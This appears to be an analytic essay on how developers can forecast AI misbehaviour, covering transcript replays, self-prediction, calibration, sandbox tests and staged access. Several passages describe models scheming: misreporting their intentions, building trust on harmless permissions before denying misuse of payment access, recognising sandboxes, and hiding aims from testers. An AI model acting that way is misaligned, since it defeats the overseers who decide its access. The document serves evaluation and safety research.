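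A developer can replay a conversation by cutting it off just before a decision, having a new model write the next step, and grading the result. In a large sample of ordinary conversations from an older model, the share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. The developer can later check this forecast against the released model's behavior. If 3 in 10,000 replayed replies are bad and the released model gives 6 in 10,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of two. The method needs no new access, and the prompts contain fewer signs of a test because real users wrote them.

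Replaying recorded conversations can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n replays will show no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, even 100,000 replays have a 37% chance of missing it. Replays are also less suited to agents than to chat, because after the first new action the rest of the record no longer matches what the agent has done.

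Anthropic replayed its incident transcripts with newer models, giving each one a single turn at the point where the original model was about to do harm. This test is narrower than forecasting from everyday traffic, because all the transcripts came from cases that had gone badly. The table shows roughly how often each model avoided doing harm.

| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
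|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

Opus 5 looks completely safe on the first transcript and completely unsafe on the second, and its 31% rate of severe harm in the simulated exercise would have been hard to guess from either result. Anthropic warns that a replay puts another model's actions into the new model's context, and that one turn is a poor guide to a long run. Opus 5 might never have reached the point where the replay began, or might have reached it by a worse route.

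The replays also let researchers compare models' answers with their actions by asking each model, right after the harmful step, whether the reasoning in the transcript had been biased. Opus 5 said it had been nearly every time on all three transcripts, including the one on which it had almost never refrained from that step. However, another model had written the reasoning, and Anthropic cautions that a model may answer differently about its own.

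## Whether self-prediction can stand in for dangerous access

If a developer could trust a model's predictions of its own behavior, she could find out how it would use dangerous access without first granting it. She could describe the access, ask the model how often it would misuse it, and use the answer to decide whether to grant it. So far, models have predicted their own behavior poorly even where researchers could safely check the predictions, and some obstacles would remain even if the predictions became accurate.

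### Why developers would want a substitute

Questions are cheap and harmless, and they can also cover situations that nobody can stage. One example, from Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), is how an AI system would behave if someone had factored RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. An evaluator could not fake this convincingly, because the model could multiply the supposed factors and see that they were wrong. Other situations, such as tasks that take many months, can be staged but are too expensive to repeat.

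The need for a substitute also grows as models improve. Carlsmith points out that a more capable system has dangerous options in more places, so fewer tests of it are safe. For example, a model that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security. The 2026 attacks by models on outside organisations happened during tests.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Suppose the company with the sales-report agent wants to give it full control of the payment system, and the model predicts that it would misuse this control 1% of the time. The only direct way to test that prediction is to give the model control. The developer can instead test the model's predictions about safer kinds of access and assume that its prediction about the payment system errs in the same way.

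To calibrate the model's forecasts, she would first ask it how often it would overstep each of forty harmless permissions, such as posting in a chat channel or deleting temporary files, and then measure how often it does. If it oversteps about twice as often as it predicts, she would extrapolate by doubling its forecast for the payment system from 1% to 2%.

Calibration can remove a consistent bias only if the forecasts are higher where the behaviour is more frequent. If a model predicts 0% for all forty permissions, doubling its forecasts still gives her 0%. She could replace each zero with the average rate she measured, but that estimate would not use the model's answers.

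*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gives an idea of how much calibrating a model's forecasts can help. In this earlier version of the work-contract experiment, the researchers accepted or declined each contract according to the model's stated chance of success. When they took GPT-4.1's estimates at face value, they accepted every contract and the expected profit was zero. When they used its actual record to choose the cut-off, they accepted only tasks where it claimed a chance above 97%, and the expected profit rose to about 10 cents per contract offered, compared with 50 cents for perfect self-knowledge. For tasks that the models nearly always solved or nearly always failed, even calibrated estimates did no better than chance. These were older models forecasting success rather than misconduct, but serious misuse is also likely to be rare, so forecasts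 of it could have the same problem.

Extrapolation is harder still. The developer can train and test the model only on safe options but needs it to behave well when it has dangerous ones, and she cannot try again after a catastrophic failure. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls the first attempt at which failure would be catastrophic the "first critical try".

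Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) argues that calling something a "first critical try" proves little by itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try at finding out whether the water is poisoned, but that doesn't matter because the water is almost certainly safe. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt because they had learned enough from similar but less risky work. So the dispute is about whether safe tests resemble dangerous access closely enough to learn from.

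Yudkowsky and Soares, in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that tests run while an AI system could not kill everyone if it tried do not show what it would do once it could. They call these two periods "Before" and "After". They compare testing a system Before to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted as the real dictator of a country. The townspeople are watching Bob and can throw him out, so his restraint is little evidence of what he would do with an army. A developer could try to trick a system into believing it had the power to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that can be fooled is not the one the developer is worried about, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail.

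Asking Bob what he would do with an army does not avoid this problem. His forecast could in principle anticipate a change in conduct that nothing in his record suggests. But he has never commanded an army, and accurate forecasts about running a town would not show that he knows what he would do with an army. The developer still has to assume, without testing it, that accuracy in some forecasts carries over to others.

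In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), alignment researcher Boaz Barak disputes the sharp division between Before and After. He argues that capabilities have grown continuously and that companies hand over responsibility gradually. In the analogy, many Bobs would work as interns and managers, and perhaps govern a town and a province, before anyone put one in charge of a country. For the danger to stay hidden, every Bob would have to conceal his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures along the way.

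In the discussion under Barak's post, one participant argues that a new setting need not differ in any way that matters, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another replies that however gradual the progress, developers still reach a point where they can no longer learn from their failures. A third imagines that models learn to reliably hide their aims long before they can take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the models that hide badly, which might differ from those that hide well.

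The 2026 incidents fit Barak's expectation of visible failures along the way, although they cannot show whether other models were hiding anything. His reply is strongest for the access that companies usually grant, where a failure does damage but the company can still correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case where a single failure would make correction impossible. A review in Lawfare (2025) lists three open questions on which Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis depends, including what happens before the first superhuman systems.

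Carlsmith suggests a way to test extrapolation. He imagines an AI system with a button that gives it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. The developer trains the system not to press the button, but cannot include fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, in training or testing. She can also leave fans of several other teams out of training, then check whether the system still refrains when it first meets them. If it does, there is little reason to expect it to press the button when it meets Dolphins fans.

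Developers could treat forecasts the same way. The developer in the payment example could work out her correction using only chat and file permissions, apply it to forecasts about email, and then measure what the model does when given email access. If the correction held for several new kinds of access, she would have some reason to trust it for the next similar one. Carlsmith concedes that the move to dangerous options may be unlike any move she can study safely. He also thinks the approach works only if the model is not trying to mislead her.

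Another difficulty is that some dangerous options are available only to groups of AI systems. Carlsmith distinguishes a single system that could take over alone from a set of systems that could do so only together. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a model may correctly predict what it would do alone but not what it would do as one of a thousand agents.

### The incentive to misreport

Calibration assumes that a model errs in the same way about safe and dangerous options, but a model that hides its aims would not. Suppose a model wants control of the payment system for its own purposes and knows that the developer grants access based on its forecasts. Its best strategy would be to predict accurately how it would handle chat messages and temporary files, including small lapses, and then falsely deny that it would misuse the payment system. A better record on the harmless permissions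 would make that denial more convincing.

Carlsmith calls this kind of strategic deception in pursuit of power "scheming." He thinks preventing it is probably the hardest part of giving AI systems safe motivations, because a scheming model tries to behave just like a safe one. Self-prediction may therefore fail where it matters most. Greater self-knowledge makes a model's answers more useful only if the model is honest, since a scheming model can use it to identify what to conceal.

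A model can also learn to deny misuse even if it isn't scheming. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it stops predicting misuse, then releases it, she selects for denials whether or not the behaviour improves. Training a model on a detection method and using the method only to check the result can both favour models that conceal more, but Carlsmith expects training on the method to do so much faster. A developer who wants informative answers should therefore not train on them.

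One reply to this worry is that Barak's doubt that models could hide perfectly applies to forecasts as well as to conduct, since a model would have to keep its story consistent over thousands of differently worded questions. Another, from Carlsmith, is that developers may be able to change a scheming model's incentives so that revealing its aims becomes its best option. Neither reply gives a developer much help in judging whether a particular denial is true. A model can easily stay consistent if it always answers "no", and it will respond to a promised reward for candour only if it believes the promise.

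Simulated access has both problems to a lesser degree. Only real access can confirm that a simulation predicted real behaviour, and a scheming model will behave well in any simulation it recognises. But deceiving a questioner is easier than passing many simulations. A model only has to know what the developer wants to hear to give a reassuring answer, whereas it can be exposed by failing to recognise a single simulated opportunity as false.

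Carlsmith calls such false opportunities "fake rogue options". He writes that if they always worked, they would solve much of the problem of testing dangerous behaviour. He does not think developers can count on them, because a system cleverer than its testers will probably notice the deception and wait for a real chance. Tools that directly alter a model's internal representation of its situation might make the deception more convincing.

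### What a denial and an admission are worth

How much an answer should change a developer's mind depends on how often models that would misuse access give it, compared with models that would not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of models would misuse a certain kind of access, and that 95% of these deny it when asked. Of the other models, 99% correctly deny it and 1% wrongly say that they would misuse the access. For 1,000 models, the answers would be as follows.

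| | Deny | Admit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would misuse the access | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Would not misuse it | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| All models | 986 | 14 | 1,000 |

Of the 986 models that deny they would misuse the access, 95 would misuse it, so a denial lowers the probability of misuse only from 10% to 9.6%. Of the 14 that admit it, 5 would misuse the access, so an admission raises the probability to about 36%. A denial is weak evidence because both kinds of model nearly always give one. An admission is five times as common among models that would misuse the access, but only 5 of those 100 models make one.

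Repeating the question does not help much, because a model that denies misuse once will probably deny it again for the same reason. A hundred denials would bring the probability of misuse below 0.2% if each were independent evidence, but the later ones add almost nothing. For a single denial to bring the probability down from 10% to 1%, 91 of every 100 models that would misuse the access would have to admit it. Developers could estimate the share that would admit it by questioning models already caught misbehaving, although such models might be more candid than those that have not been caught.

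By comparison, a developer might run a model 300 times in a sandbox where it could misuse the access, and see no misuse. If the model misused the access in 1% of such runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If each of the 100 bad models in the example would misuse the access in at least 1% of these runs, an average of no more than five would pass, along with all 900 others. Passing would lower the probability that a model is bad from 10% to about 0.5%.

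This bound holds only for situations like those in the 300 runs, which all used a single scenario. Suppose the sandbox resembles 95% of the nights on which the sales-report agent will work, but on the other 5% the database team is away and the report is urgent. The runs give no bound on how often the agent would misuse the password on those nights. If it did so on all of them, the rate over all nights could be almost 6%, even though the sandbox rate was below 1%. The same problem arises if the model recognises the sandbox, because its clean runs then come from a setting that no real night resembles.

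### What the partial substitutes can replace

A developer can limit a model's dangerous access by combining questions with tests instead of running a full trial. She could start by asking the model what AI agents in general would do. In Blandfort and Pawar's results on PropensityBench, models that saw the exact items predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.06, but their predictions about AI agents in general reached 0.43. With only a description, the figures in *Strangers to Themselves* were 0.00 and 0.26. Direct self-reports also understated misuse on these tests by 42 percentage points on average, a bias that the generic question mostly avoids. A developer can therefore ask the generic question instead of "would you?" to learn which situations tempt AI agents, but not to learn how her model differs from others. On the airline policy test, where models differed most, the generic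 answers were useless, with a correlation of −0.09 when models saw the exact items.

Measurements of similar models are a better guide than self-prediction on average, but their accuracy varies widely between tests. Other models' behaviour predicted reward hacking at 0.89, agentic misalignment at 0.30 and the airline policy test at −0.09. These measurements can reduce early testing and help a developer choose which conditions to test first, but they don't exist for access that people have considered too dangerous to grant to any model.

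In a paired comparison, the evaluator asks which of two situations would be more likely to lead to the behaviour. For example, the evaluator might ask whether the model is more likely to use the password when the report is urgent or when the database team is away. The model doesn't state a rate, so it can't answer zero to everything. Paired comparisons had an average correlation of 0.22 with behaviour, the highest of the methods that gave the model only a description. They reached 0.21 on PropensityBench, where direct self-report had failed completely. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the answers mostly reflect what models know about AI assistants in general. Because the method ranks situations without estimating rates, it can replace self-reported rates for deciding what to test first, but it can't show whether the riskiest situation leads to misuse once in two runs or once in two thousand.

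Forced-choice probabilities provide a rough scale for comparing models that give the same answer. Two models may both answer "I would leave the password alone" every time, while one gives the alternative a probability of 5% and the other gives it 0.1%. The developer can see that difference without sampling thousands of answers. Token probabilities can also help to compare versions of a model and, as Jaipersaud and Creager found, to pick out risky cases. They cannot replace a measured rate of action, and they don't show whether an agent would find the password.

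Disabled and emulated tools come closest to real access. A disabled tool looks usable but stops before it has any effect. For example, a login function might record the attempt and return an error. An emulated tool returns an invented result, so the agent can carry on. Either can replace the harmful last step of a test, because the developer still learns whether the agent would have taken it. A disabled tool can't show what the agent would do after gaining access, and its error message may change what the agent tries next. An emulated tool can show those later steps, but only while its invented results remain believable.

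The last option is to widen real access in stages. The company could let the sales-report agent read tables, then change a copy of the database, then one live table that has a backup, and finally the other live tables. The developer records the model's forecast before each stage and afterwards compares it with what happened. This replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones, much as Barak describes researchers learning from each generation of models about the next. It also lets the developer test fairly whether self-prediction adds anything to the record of earlier stages.

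Carlsmith recommends keeping the model's capabilities fixed while its options widen. He suggests that giving a kind friend the chance to steal your money is different from doing so after giving that friend a drug that greatly increases intelligence. A company that upgraded the model and gave it access to the live database in the same week could not rely on what it had learned from the old model.

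Staged access is only as safe as the company's ability to notice a failure and reverse it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) makes that ability the priority for early advanced systems, and proposes building and testing safeguards that let a developer correct course after releasing a misaligned model. Staged access is also slow, since 300 trials without a failure take about ten months at one run a night. It can replace granting dangerous access all at once only up to the first stage at which a failure would be irreversible, and a model waiting until that stage to misbehave would have passed all the earlier ones.

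### What "I would not" supports

Suppose a developer shows the model the whole situation, including the file and the deadline, and it answers, "I would not use the password." This answer should hardly change her estimate of how often the model will log in. She can infer from it that the model recognises that people would object to its using the password, so if it later logs in anyway, she has some reason to look for causes other than ignorance of the rule.

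A model's reason for saying it would not do something may be more useful than the denial itself. If the model says it would not use a password because it belongs to a colleague, developers can test it with a file that doesn't say whose password it is. The 2026 incidents showed how much can depend on such a condition. Developers who understand that the denial assumes the model would see the situation as they described it will know which parts of the description to vary in the sandbox.

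If the model predicts that it would log in, or if a new version predicts this when the old one predicted the opposite, she should investigate before granting access. Such a prediction may be a false alarm, as most were in the invented example, but checking it in a sandbox takes little effort.

She has no safe way to test the agent with full control of the payment system, and the model's denial is too weak as evidence to replace such a test. She can still give the agent a small spending limit and require a person to approve anything above it. The limit should reflect how much the company can afford to lose if the model's answer is wrong.
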